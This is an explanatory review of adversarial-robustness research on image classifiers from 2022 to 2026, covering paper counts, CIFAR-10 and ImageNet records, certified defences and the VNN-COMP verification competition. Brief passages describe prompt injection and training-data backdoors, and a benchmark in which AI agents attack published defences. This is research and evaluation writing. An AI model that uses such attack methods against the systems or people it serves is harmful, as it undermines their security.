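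Javier Rando, who worked with Carlini on both 2025 papers, also moved to Anthropic. Rando was at ETH Zurich in March 2025, but the version of Rando and colleagues' paper published at the ICML conference in 2026 lists both Rando and Carlini at Anthropic.

Other well-known figures from image robustness took on roles addressing AI risk more broadly. Dan Hendrycks, who created ImageNet-C and the standard baseline for detecting unfamiliar images, co-founded the Center for AI Safety in 2022. In 2023 Aleksander Mądry took leave from MIT to lead OpenAI's Preparedness team, which assesses whether new models could cause catastrophic harm. Zico Kolter, who co-wrote the main paper on randomized smoothing, joined OpenAI's board in 2024 while remaining a professor at Carnegie Mellon University.

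These careers show where some of the most prominent people went but are a poor guide to what most researchers did. Paper counts cover more of the field.

### The number of papers

For several years Carlini kept a list of all papers on adversarial examples posted to arXiv, the main preprint server for machine learning. The total was more than 1,000 in November 2019, according to Carlini's reading list (2018). In 2023, Mangal and colleagues cautiously estimated that arXiv would have more than 8,000 papers on adversarial robustness by 2024. Carlini's list had 13,697 entries when Carlini stopped updating it in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*.

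These totals imply an average of roughly 140 new papers a month from late 2019 to the start of 2024, then about 280 a month until September 2025. Both averages are rough because the earlier totals are round numbers, and the second is too high if the true total at the start of 2024 was well above 8,000. Even so, they don't suggest that researchers wrote fewer papers after ChatGPT's release.

A separate search by Carlini, Rando and colleagues gave a somewhat lower total. They ran a simple classifier over 612,495 arXiv papers from the previous ten years and found just over 10,000 that might concern adversarial examples. They then used a language model to pick out 1,652 that might propose defences. This filter was set to include doubtful cases, so the real number of defence papers is probably lower.

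A research group at Waseda University has continued Carlini's list with a program trained on the original entries. The program scores each new arXiv paper by the words it contains, and the list includes every paper that scores at least 40%. The program added 2,806 papers from 15 September 2025 to 1 September 2026, or about 240 a month. It added 220 in July 2026 and 226 in August.

The change from about 280 to 240 papers a month is too small to show a decline, because the selection method also changed. In tests, the program separated Carlini's entries from other papers almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 99.8%. But those tests used the original list, so they don't show how well the program handles new topics. It also has to pick out a few hundred papers from a very large number. If it screened 40,000 papers a month and wrongly accepted 0.2% of them, that would add 80 papers. The August list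 contains some odd entries, including one on monitoring processors for a hardware flaw called Spectre and another on a mathematical game about allocating defences.

The list also covers topics other than adversarial examples in the original sense. Eleven of the August titles mention prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model will read. About 30 mention poisoning or backdoors, which usually involve tampering with a model's training data or documents it uses.

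*AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) counted the attack and defence papers cited in surveys of the field. Attack papers outnumbered defence papers from about 2016, by the widest margin in 2021, and the gap seemed to narrow after 2022. The paper warns against reading much into the narrowing, because surveys take years to write and publish, so they miss much of the recent work.

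### What the August 2026 papers studied

The titles on the Waseda list show how far the subject matter has changed. The table below assigns each of the 226 August papers to one group, based on the system named in its title. The image-classifier group also includes papers whose titles mention adversarial examples or adversarial training but name no system, so it is larger than it would be under a stricter rule.

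| System named in the title | Papers | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | 22 | 9.7 |
| Other vision systems, such as object detectors, face recognition and image generators | 31 | 13.7 |
| Vision-language models, including robots that follow written instructions | 26 | 11.5 |
| Language models and agents built on them | 88 | 38.9 |
| Everything else, such as malware detectors, speech, network security and theory | 59 | 26.1 |

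There were four times as many papers on language models as on image classifiers. Papers on vision of all kinds, including vision-language models, made up 35% of the total. Some titles could go in more than one group, but moving a few would not change the overall pattern.

Of the 40 papers that most resemble Carlini's original list (those scoring 90% or higher), however, 20 concerned vision alone and only three concerned language models. Language models accounted for more than half of the papers that scored below 50%. The shares therefore depend heavily on the cut-off, and a stricter one would make the field look much more like it did before ChatGPT.

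*Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) found more than 400 papers on the subject in six leading conferences and journals over three years. Most of this work used vision models, even in general machine-learning venues. If vision also made up most of the roughly 140 papers a month on Carlini's list in those years, there were at least 70 vision papers a month. In August 2026 there were 53 on vision alone, or 79 with vision-language models included. The number of papers on vision alone has therefore probably fallen, but this comparison is too rough to show by how much.

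Vision's share of attention has probably fallen more than its number of papers, because research on language models grew quickly. If vision alone made up most of Carlini's list before ChatGPT, its share has since fallen by more than half, to 23% of the Waseda list in August 2026. At the August rate, researchers would still write about 260 papers a year on image classifiers.

Conference workshops also changed their focus. CVPR, the largest computer-vision conference, holds a yearly workshop on adversarial machine learning. Its theme was "Art of Robustness" in 2023 and "Robustness of Foundation Models" in 2024. By 2026 it was "Safety of Vision-Language Agents", according to the proceedings of CVF's *The 6th Workshop of Adversarial Machine Learning on Computer Vision* (2026). Organisers choose themes partly to attract submissions, so the papers are better evidence of what people were working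 on. Of the seven published in 2026, four dealt with vision-language models, including two on defending them against altered images. Two others studied how shadows can make a classifier misread a traffic sign, and the last tested large vision models on common image distortions.

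## Adversarial training of vision models, 2023 to 2026

Between the end of 2021 and June 2024, the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 66.6% to 75.3% under the usual L-infinity budget of 8/255. Most of the gain came from training on more and better artificial images. The public leaderboard, RobustBench, then stopped changing. In July 2026 its newest model still dated from 2024, according to *VanillaBench*. Researchers studying the slow progress also found that the test is flawed because some attacked images no longer look like their labeled class.

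### Better artificial images

Rebuffi and colleagues showed in 2021 that images from a diffusion model could largely replace outside photographs in adversarial training. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) kept almost the same training procedure but replaced the diffusion model from 2020 with a better one from 2022, called EDM. The usual measure of a generator is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is zero if they match. EDM lowered the FID from 3.17 to 1.97, although people can't tell the two models' pictures apart. EDM could also produce images of a requested class, so each image came with a label.

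Wang and colleagues used 50 million synthetic images to reach 70.69% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, 4.6 points above the best earlier model trained without photographs from outside the dataset. Clean accuracy was 93.25%. On CIFAR-100, they raised the best robust accuracy from 34.6% to 42.7%.

Both the number and the quality of the images mattered. The same large network scored 65.5% with one million images, 67.9% with five million and 70.7% with 50 million, but it also trained for longer each time, so the extra images don't account for the whole increase. The effect of quality is clearer, because a smaller network reached 63.4% with one million EDM images, matching an earlier network of the same design trained on 100 million images from the older generator.

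Generated images help because they prevent robust overfitting, in which a model becomes less robust on new images late in training. Wang and colleagues found that robust overfitting disappeared when they used the EDM images. The best model trained for 2,000 rounds of 50,000 images each, and four fifths of the images in each round were generated. It saw each generated image 1.6 times on average and each original 400 times, compared with 2,000 times if it had trained on the originals alone.

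Artificial images help more when their generator has learned from more real photographs. Wang and colleagues also ran tests on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. A network trained without artificial images had 21.6% robust accuracy. Adding one million images from a generator trained only on TinyImageNet raised this to 23.4%, while using one million from a generator trained on the full ImageNet instead raised it to 31.3%.

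Later in 2023, Peng, Xu and colleagues raised the CIFAR-10 record slightly, to 71.07%, by changing the design of the network.

### A scaling law for robustness

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in the United States studied how far this approach could go with more computation. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a network's loss from its size and the amount of training data. Language model developers use these formulas to decide how large a model to train on a given budget.

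The team trained eight sizes of network, with between 6 million and 316 million weights, on CIFAR-10 images from seven generators. The FID of these images ranged from 1.65 to 35.5, and the training sets had between 5 million and 100 million images. With rare exceptions, each network saw each image only once, so the results show the value of each additional image. The main formula is equivalent to

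L = A / N^α + B · (1 + FID)^v / D^β + E · (1 + FID)^u

Here L is the TRADES loss on test images, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training images. The other letters are constants fitted to the results. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second as the training set grows. The third is the loss that remains however large both become. Lower-quality images have a higher FID, which raises the second and third terms.

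Bartoldson and colleagues fitted most of the constants to 40 runs with the best generator, then fitted u and v to runs with three other generators. The formula accurately predicted the losses for two generators not used in the fitting. It fitted poorly when they included the worst generator, so they also tried a more complicated formula, which led to similar conclusions.

According to the main formula, the best way to use ten times as much computation is to make the network about 3.0 times larger and the training set about 3.3 times larger. Wang's record model was too large for its training set. With the same amount of computation, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network less than a third the size that reached 71.6% robust accuracy, almost a point higher than Wang's. Their best model used more computation and reached 73.71%, with 93.68% clean accuracy. Another model, trained without any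 real photographs, reached 71.7%.

The formula also predicts that robust accuracy would level off at about 90%, even with a perfect generator, unlimited images and an unlimited network. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that reaching human performance, which they also put at about 90%, would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years of computing on 25,000 leading graphics cards.

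These figures are rough. The largest training run used to fit the formula took about 2.5 × 10²⁰ operations by the team's rule for estimating computation, so the estimate extrapolates to four billion times as much computation. It also assumes that network designs and training methods stay the same. The formula is better evidence that scaling up current methods is impractical than that no method could pass 90%.

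### Attacked images that also fool people

Bartoldson and colleagues then checked whether the test could explain a ceiling of 90%. AutoAttack had fooled their best network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled these attacked images. The three people got about 64% right on average, and each did at least 21% worse than on the unaltered versions. If the people and GPT-4 had labelled the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, the people would have averaged 90.5% on the whole test and GPT-4 would have scored 85.3%.

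The team counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four labellers got it right, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid. In 39% of these, the attack had produced a recognisable object of another class, and most of the people made the same mistake as the network. The rest no longer showed any clear object. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.7% to 79.5%, and the people's average rises from 90.5% to 96.5%.

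Changing each pixel value by at most eight brightness levels is sometimes enough to turn a 32-pixel-wide image into one that people would take for a different class. This complicates the argument in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that some classifier must be both accurate and robust because test images of different classes lie far apart. The altered image doesn't have to match another test image for the attack to work.

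The study was small, and the people who labelled the images knew its purpose. The attacks targeted the network, so the people's 90.5% score does not show how well they would classify images designed to fool humans. The team checked only images the network had misclassified, so removing the invalid ones could only raise its score. The close match between the people's average and the projected ceiling may therefore be partly luck. Still, more than a quarter of the best network's errors under attack were on images whose labels people could not reliably recognise, so the gap between its accuracy and 100% overstates how much it could still improve.

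### The current record and its weak point

The present record comes from a method that changes a network after training. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, started from the idea that adversarial training weakens the fragile patterns in a network but does not remove them all. They recorded the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each channel, a group of related values inside the network, over all the training images. Before each activation function, their method then replaces a value a as follows:

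new value = μ if |a − μ| ≤ ασ, and a otherwise

If a channel has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and α is 0.25, every value between 1.75 and 2.25 becomes 2. An attacker who moves a value from 1.9 to 2.1 therefore achieves nothing, while larger differences, which matter more to the classification, pass through unchanged. If α is too large, the method also removes useful information. On one ImageNet network, setting α to 0.5 lowered clean accuracy from 73.6% to 61.8% and also reduced robustness.

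MeanSparse raised the robust accuracy of Bartoldson's best network from 73.71% to 75.28% and left its clean accuracy almost unchanged. Collecting the means and standard deviations on CIFAR-10 took less than two minutes for the two networks that Amini and colleagues timed.

But MeanSparse's replacement step is flat around the mean, and Amini and colleagues acknowledge that it masks gradients, which can make a defence look stronger than it is. In their tests, MeanSparse also helped against attacks that don't use gradients. An adaptive attack lowered the modified network's robust accuracy slightly, but it stayed well above the original network's. However, inventors of defences have often missed attacks that outsiders found later, so the last 1.6 points of the record are less certain than the rest. A successful attack on MeanSparse would probably leave most of the robustness in place, because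 Amini and colleagues added it to a network that was already robust. The method did not improve the robustness of ordinary networks.

| Work | Date | Main change | Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | February 2023 | Better generated images | 70.69 | 93.25 |
| Peng and colleagues | 2023 | New network design | 71.07 | 93.27 |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | April 2024 | More computation, better balance of size and data | 73.71 | 93.68 |
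| Amini and colleagues | June 2024 | Small internal variations removed after training | 75.28 | 93.63 |

The dates in the table are the papers' dates. In July 2026, MeanSparse networks led all four leaderboard rankings that VanillaBench covered. The CIFAR-10 leader was 5.9 points less accurate on clean images than the best ordinary model.

### ImageNet and vision transformers

MeanSparse also holds the ImageNet record, with 62.12% robust accuracy. The ImageNet budget is 4/255, half the CIFAR-10 budget, so the two scores are not comparable. The underlying network, Swin-L, had 59.56% robust accuracy before MeanSparse was applied. Swin-L is a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and combines information across them. Most earlier robust models were convolutional networks, which pass small filters across the image.

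In tests for *EasyRobust* (2025), a toolkit for training robust vision models, the five most robust ImageNet networks were all vision transformers. Training procedure also mattered, since one of the toolkit's small transformers scored 3.7 points higher under AutoAttack than an earlier model of the same size. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) also names adversarially trained Swin transformers as the state of the art.

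Convolutional networks were close behind, however. On the leaderboard that Amini and colleagues used, Swin-L ranked only two places above ConvNeXt-L, a modern convolutional network. Both models came from the same research group, so differences in training are less likely to explain the result than if they had come from different groups.

Robust ImageNet models lose more clean accuracy. The leading one classifies 78.8% of unaltered photographs correctly, compared with 91.0% for the best ordinary model. Part of that gap comes from differences in network design. VanillaBench compared each of the 30 robust ImageNet models with an ordinary network of the same or a closely related design and found an average loss of 8.5 percentage points.

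Resistance to small image changes also doesn't guarantee that a network groups objects as people do, according to *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), a study of 21 robust ImageNet classifiers, including ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L. Bartoldson's network, however, made some of the same mistakes as the people it was compared with.

### Why the record stopped rising

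The best CIFAR-10 score rose from 44.0% in 2017 to 66.6% in 2021, or about 5.7 points a year. It rose by about 2.9 points a year from 2021 to 2024, and the leaderboard showed no gain from then until July 2026.

The slowdown up to 2024 looks much smaller if the real ceiling is about 90%. The distance to that ceiling shrank from 46.0 to 23.4 points before 2021, or about 15% a year, and then to 14.7 points, or about 14% a year (11% without MeanSparse). Researchers were removing nearly the same share of the remaining errors each year, so the yearly gains shrank as fewer errors were left.

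Each improvement also took more computation. Training Bartoldson's best model to sort tiny pictures into ten classes took more than 10²¹ operations. By the rule of thumb his team used for language models, that is at least a fortieth of the computation used to train Llama 7B, a general-purpose language model. Few university groups can afford many such runs, and the scaling law predicts that each further gain will take far more computation.

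New entries probably stopped altogether partly because researchers lost interest in the ranking. Difficulty and cost do not fully explain the stop, since MeanSparse had raised the record by 1.6 points with almost no computation, and a group with a new idea could have tested it on the published networks in the same way. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a shift of adversarial research towards language models. However, the leaderboard includes only models that meet its rules and that someone has added, so a better model could exist without appearing there.

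*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) describes a second use for diffusion models in adversarial training. Besides training on generated images, the classifier learns to match a diffusion model's internal representations. These representations are already partly robust, and matching them improved adversarial training on all the datasets tested.

Governments and private funders supported this later work. Bartoldson and colleagues worked under a contract with the US Department of Energy, Germany's research ministry funded VanillaBench, and Taiwan's National Science and Technology Council supported the new work on diffusion models. Two private funders, the Simons Foundation and Schmidt Sciences, supported researchers behind *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026).

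### Testing defences with AI agents

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks could not be automated. In 2025, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues built AutoAdvExBench to measure how well AI agents could carry out these attacks. An agent is a language model that can run programs, read the results and decide what to do next.

The benchmark has 51 working implementations of defences from 46 published papers, and 24 exercises from a Google self-study course that reproduce published defences in short, clean code. For each defence, the agent receives the code, 1,000 images and a perturbation budget, and must alter the images within that budget. The defence counts as broken if its accuracy falls below half its level on unaltered images. A program can check this, and human researchers do the same task when they evaluate a defence.

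General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences. Carlini and colleagues then built an agent that worked through the task in stages and checked its progress after each one. The first two rows below come from their original paper of March 2025, and the others come from the conference version published that July, in which they added newer models.

| Agent | Exercises broken (%) | Published defences broken (%) |
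|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75 | 13 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79 | 30 |
| Best combination of agents | 87 | 37 |

Much of the difficulty came from the researchers' code rather than the strength of their defences. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 published defences running in the required form, obtained usable gradients for 22 and broke 11. None of the models in the first test broke any of the 16 defences written for an obsolete version of TensorFlow, because they kept calling functions that version did not have. Giving an agent the paper describing a successful attack on the defence it was attacking made little difference.

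A defence that these agents fail to break is therefore not necessarily robust. A successful attack doesn't always prove a defence weak either, since Carlini and colleagues may have used simplified versions or poor settings for some defences. The agents' models could also have seen published attacks on some of the defences in training, although the low scores suggest this helped little.

Agents could nevertheless help with the shortage of qualified reviewers that Carlini described in 2020. In the first test, attacking one defence cost between $0.51 and $3.74, depending on the model. At those prices, a large conference could have tested 100 submitted defences for less than $400 and asked for a better evaluation of any that failed.

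In March 2026, the benchmark's public log, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, still listed no model newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Language models have become much better at working with unfamiliar code since the 2025 tests, so the 37% score probably understates what current agents could do.

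## Certified robustness and verification competitions, 2022 to 2026

A defence that survives every known attack may fail against the next one, so some researchers kept working on proofs of robustness after attention had moved to language models. Their largest gain on ImageNet came in 2022, from putting a diffusion model in front of an ordinary classifier. Training networks to be easier to verify brought smaller gains. Verification also developed into a small, organised field around an annual competition, VNN-COMP. Eleven teams entered it in 2026, as many as in 2022, but most of its benchmarks do not concern image classification.

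### Removing the noise with a diffusion model

Randomized smoothing works only if the classifier can recognise very noisy images, and denoised smoothing (2020) used a purpose-built network to clean them first. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, did the cleaning with a published diffusion model, which its developers had trained to generate pictures. Such a model learns to recover an image x from a noisy version

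x_t = √α_t · x + √(1 − α_t) · noise

where α_t falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as the step number t rises. To classify one noisy copy of a photograph, the method takes these steps:

1. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ.
2. Find the step t at which the diffusion model expects this much noise, by solving (1 − α_t)/α_t = σ².
3. Multiply the noisy image by √α_t, so that it matches the images the model saw in training.
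4. Run the diffusion model once to estimate the clean image.
5. Pass the estimate to an ordinary classifier.

For example, if σ is 0.5 on the diffusion model's pixel scale, α_t is 0.8. Repeating the steps for thousands of noisy copies gives the vote shares, which the formula from Cohen and colleagues converts into a certified radius. Neither network needs further training.

Diffusion models normally generate an image over hundreds of steps, but Carlini and colleagues got better results from a single step. Repeated steps gave sharper images with some invented details, which could belong to a different class. A single step gave a blurry image that the classifier usually labelled correctly.

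The table compares certified accuracy on ImageNet, in percent, at several L2 radii. The middle row shows the best earlier result at each radius among the smoothing methods that Carlini and colleagues listed.

| Method | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues (2019) | 49.0 | 37.0 | 29.0 | 19.0 | 12.0 |
| Best earlier smoothing result | 57.0 | 44.6 | 39.8 | 30.4 | 23.4 |
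| Diffusion model and ordinary classifier | 71.1 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 29.5 | 13.1 |

At a radius of 0.5, the new method gained 14 points and classified 82.8% of unaltered photographs correctly. At 1.5 and above, networks trained for smoothing were still better. Carlini and colleagues suspect this is because the diffusion model generates content that was not in the photograph when the noise is very strong. The number of noisy copies probably mattered too. Carlini and colleagues used 10,000 copies per photograph, so certifying a radius of 3.0 with σ at 1.0 required that no more than three copies get a different label. With the 100,000 copies that Cohen and colleagues used, the limit would be about 100.

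The ordinary classifier was trained on more images than ImageNet's standard training set contains, which may explain part of the gain. However, a test on CIFAR-10 suggests that extra data was not essential. Certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 was 63.8% when both networks were trained only on CIFAR-10 and the classifier was then fine-tuned on denoised images. A larger classifier trained with outside data reached 65.5%.

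The method is too slow for most uses. Carlini and colleagues report that denoising and classifying takes 1.5 seconds per ImageNet photograph on an A100 graphics card, with 32 images processed together. At that rate, the 10,000 passes for one certificate would take more than four hours, or about eight minutes if the 1.5 seconds covers the whole batch of 32.

Later researchers adapted the same design to other models. *Adversarial Robustification via Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) puts a text-to-image model in front of CLIP and adapts that model with a few images it generates itself. The method needs no training data, yet it improved CLIP's certified robustness on several tasks by more than earlier methods that used full training sets. *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (2024) continues the work on fine-tuning existing classifiers.

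### Certified training and Lipschitz networks

Smoothing is weak against L-infinity attacks on large images, so certified training remained the main alternative. One leading method, MTL-IBP, minimises a weighted average of the loss on images altered by an ordinary attack and the worst-case loss from interval bounds. The trainer can give the interval loss just enough weight to make proofs possible, which reduces accuracy less than relying on it heavily.

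For the 2026 competition, Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained six networks with MTL-IBP and tried to verify their answers on 10,000 test images each. The verifier, αβ-CROWN, had up to 1,000 seconds per image. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, give the results, all in percent:

| Images and L-infinity budget | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Verifier ran out of time |
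|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.5 | 66.0 | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4 | 60.3 | 14.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.2 | 35.5 | 1.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7 | 34.6 | 1.3 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.2 | 27.8 | 2.4 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9 | 28.4 | 4.0 |

At the smaller CIFAR-10 budget, the certified accuracy of 66.0% is 12 points above the 54.0% that CROWN-IBP had reached by 2020. At 8/255, certified accuracy is 35.5%, only 3.5 points above the 32.0% that Gowal and colleagues reported in 2018. The best adversarially trained network scores 75.3% under attack at 8/255.

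The time limit makes some of these networks hard to compare. The wide CIFAR-10 network has a lower certified accuracy at 2/255 than the standard one, but it could be more robust. If every undecided image were robust, the wide network would reach 74.6% and the standard one 72.6%. Across all six networks, the verifier spent about 35 days of computing time on 2,994 of 60,000 cases that it failed to decide. Kaulen argues that verification is becoming a major bottleneck, because better training has little practical value if checking the result takes too much computation.

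Lipschitz networks avoid this slow search. Their design or training limits how fast the scores can change as the image changes. If the gap between the top two scores can shrink by at most K per unit of distance, an image with a gap of m has a certified radius of at least m/K. Computing this bound takes one pass through the network. One variant, GloRo Nets, adds a "no answer" output that gets the highest score whenever the gap is too small to guarantee the required radius.

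It is hard to keep K small without making the network too simple to classify well. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, note that Lipschitz methods can be ten times faster than randomized smoothing but support fewer network designs and often give smaller radii. Lipschitz methods have done well under L-infinity. SortNet, a Lipschitz network from 2022, certified about 40% of CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, more than the MTL-IBP networks in the table.

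### Certificates against patches

An attacker who uses a printed sticker, or patch, can change the pixels it covers by any amount but doesn't change the rest of the image. Limits on how much each pixel can change don't describe this attack, so researchers developed separate certificates for it. PatchCleanser, which Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal published in 2022, works with any image classifier. It uses a set of masks arranged so that at least one covers the whole patch wherever the attacker puts it.

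PatchCleanser first classifies the image under each mask in turn. If all the labels agree, it returns that label. Otherwise, it tests each minority label by adding every possible second mask, one at a time, to the masked image that produced it. If a minority label stays the same under every second mask, PatchCleanser returns it. If none does, it returns the majority label.

If the classifier labels the unaltered image correctly under every pair of masks, no patch of the permitted size can change PatchCleanser's answer. One of the first-round masks always covers the patch, so the correct label appears in that round and survives the second. A wrong minority label can't survive, because one of the second-round masks covers the patch and restores the correct label.

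On ImageNet, PatchCleanser had 83.9% clean accuracy and 62.1% certified accuracy against a square patch covering 2% of the image. Such a patch is a much larger change than L-infinity certificates allow, but the guarantee holds only if the patch is no bigger than the defender assumed.

### How VNN-COMP works

VNN-COMP tests neural-network verifiers on a shared set of problems. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit within which the verifier must prove the property or find a counterexample. For an image classifier, the property is usually that no change to the image within a set size limit alters the predicted label. Related problems are grouped into benchmarks. Researchers can propose new benchmarks each year, and the entrants vote on them. A benchmark joins the regular track if at least half of the entrants choose it, and the extended track if at least one but fewer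 than half do.

All networks use ONNX, a common file format, and all properties use the VNN-LIB language. A new version of VNN-LIB, released in 2026, has a formal grammar and can describe properties that involve several networks. The organisers run every tool themselves on Amazon's cloud. Teams choose between machines of equal cost, such as one with 64 processor cores and one with 32 cores and a graphics card. In 2026, 10 of the 13 tools used the graphics card.

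A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, an incorrect answer loses 150, and an unanswered problem scores zero. On a 2026 benchmark about image generators, a tool called SobolBox answered 19 of 21 problems correctly and two incorrectly. Its total was 190 − 300 = −110 points, which counted as zero. SobolBox looks for the extremes of a network's output by sampling, so it can miss a counterexample and wrongly report that a property holds.

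The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100. This gives every benchmark equal weight, whether it has 12 problems or 1,080. A tool can therefore score 100 without solving every problem. On the benchmark built from Kaulen's networks, αβ-CROWN scored 100 by solving 38 of 60.

Checking the tools' answers is difficult because most of the correct answers aren't known in advance. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply a counterexample, and the organisers run the network on it. Earlier competitions allowed for rounding errors by accepting counterexamples slightly outside the permitted input range, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another got credit for a counterexample to it. Since 2026 the input must lie exactly within the range. If only the output misses its condition by a tiny amount, the tool still gets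 its points, but the organisers don't use the counterexample to penalise other tools.

This procedure can't catch an incorrect proof if no tool finds a counterexample. Two benchmarks help expose such errors. SAT ReLU turns 100 logic puzzles with known answers into networks, and SoundnessBench includes hidden counterexamples that ordinary attacks are unlikely to find. In the long term, the organisers want verifiers to produce proofs that other software can check.

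### Participation and results, 2021 to 2026

αβ-CROWN, developed by researchers at Carnegie Mellon, Northeastern, Columbia and UCLA, won VNN-COMP 2021 with the highest score and has won every competition since. Its team is now led from the University of Illinois. The table leaves out the first competition, in 2020, which αβ-CROWN did not enter. Benchmark totals from 2024 onwards include both tracks.

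| Year | Teams entered | Scored benchmarks | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 12 | – | αβ-CROWN |
| 2022 | 11 | 12 | αβ-CROWN |
| 2023 | 7 | 10 | αβ-CROWN |
| 2024 | 8 | 20 | αβ-CROWN |
| 2025 | 8 (7 ranked) | 25 (16 regular, 9 extended) | αβ-CROWN |
| 2026 | 11 | 30 (24 regular, 6 extended) | αβ-CROWN |

Participation fell after 2022 and then recovered slightly. The fall came just after ChatGPT's release, but so few teams take part that decisions by a handful of them could explain it. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that one team withdrew during that year's evaluation. All seven groups ranked in 2025 returned in 2026, and four more joined them. Two of the four were university groups, from New South Wales and Kent. The others were a developer with no affiliation and Kaulen, one of the organisers,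 who entered a deliberately simple tool as a baseline.

ARCH-COMP, a related competition, shows no such growth. In its category for neural networks that control machines such as cars and aircraft, tools check whether the whole system stays safe over time. Four tools took part in 2026, down from five in 2025. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, reused all 12 benchmarks from the year before, and the tools solved almost the same problems. The main change was speed, with one tool cutting its time on a benchmark from 232 to 66 seconds. The groups behind αβ-CROWN and CORA, a tool from Munich, entered both competitions.

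The organisers presented the 2026 VNN-COMP results in Lisbon on 24 July. These were the leading tools in the regular track, where the highest possible score was 2,400 and there were 3,373 problems:

| Tool | Score | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| αβ-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 |

Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built Vibecheck, a new verifier, in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent. It combines several known methods with a branch-and-bound search that runs on a graphics card. Ladner and colleagues recorded no incorrect answers from it and one from αβ-CROWN. The Stony Brook group's older verifier, nnenum, scored only 489.3. The result suggests that coding agents have made strong verifiers much easier to build, which may bring in more entrants. However, Bak is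 an expert who helps run the competition, so the result does not mean that a beginner could have done the same.

The winner's lead may partly reflect the choice of problems. The αβ-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24 regular benchmarks, and researchers at Stony Brook proposed three. But both tools also did well on benchmarks from other groups. For example, each solved all 186 problems about an aircraft collision-avoidance system.

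SafeIntelligence and MathWorks, which makes MATLAB, paid for the 2026 competition's computing. The US Air Force, the National Science Foundation, DARPA and the German Research Foundation funded related research. The competition takes place alongside CAV, a leading conference on checking software and hardware by mathematical proof, so its main audience differs from that of the machine-learning conferences where most attack papers appear.

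### What verifiers can prove about image classifiers

Nine of the 24 regular benchmarks in 2026 were about image classification, and another mixed image classifiers with other networks. The nine accounted for 1,075 of the 3,373 problems, or 32%. The other benchmarks covered subjects such as aircraft control, power grids, databases, malware and text.

Verifiers can now handle CIFAR-100 networks close to ResNet-18, a standard design from 2015, if the networks were trained in a way that makes them easier to verify. With a limit of 100 seconds per image, αβ-CROWN proved robustness for 127 of 200 problems, found counterexamples for 33, and left 40 unresolved. The problems were harder than average because the αβ-CROWN team, which proposed this benchmark, had left out the images that plain CROWN could certify.

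Finding counterexamples is much easier than proving robustness. Kaulen's baseline attacks each network with PGD and then tries bound propagation, without branch and bound. On CIFAR-100 it found 33 counterexamples, the same number as αβ-CROWN, but no proofs. Across the regular track, it found 1,007 counterexamples and 544 proofs. αβ-CROWN found 1,182 counterexamples and 1,982 proofs, so most of the benefit of an advanced verifier comes from its proofs.

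Current vision models are far larger than most of these networks. The benchmark for vision transformers uses two models with 68,000 to 76,000 weights each, and allows each pixel value to change by at most 1/255. Their designers kept them small because transformers are hard to verify. Neither classifies more than 62.2% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. The ImageNet classifier that Carlini and colleagues used for smoothing has 305 million weights, about 4,000 times as many.

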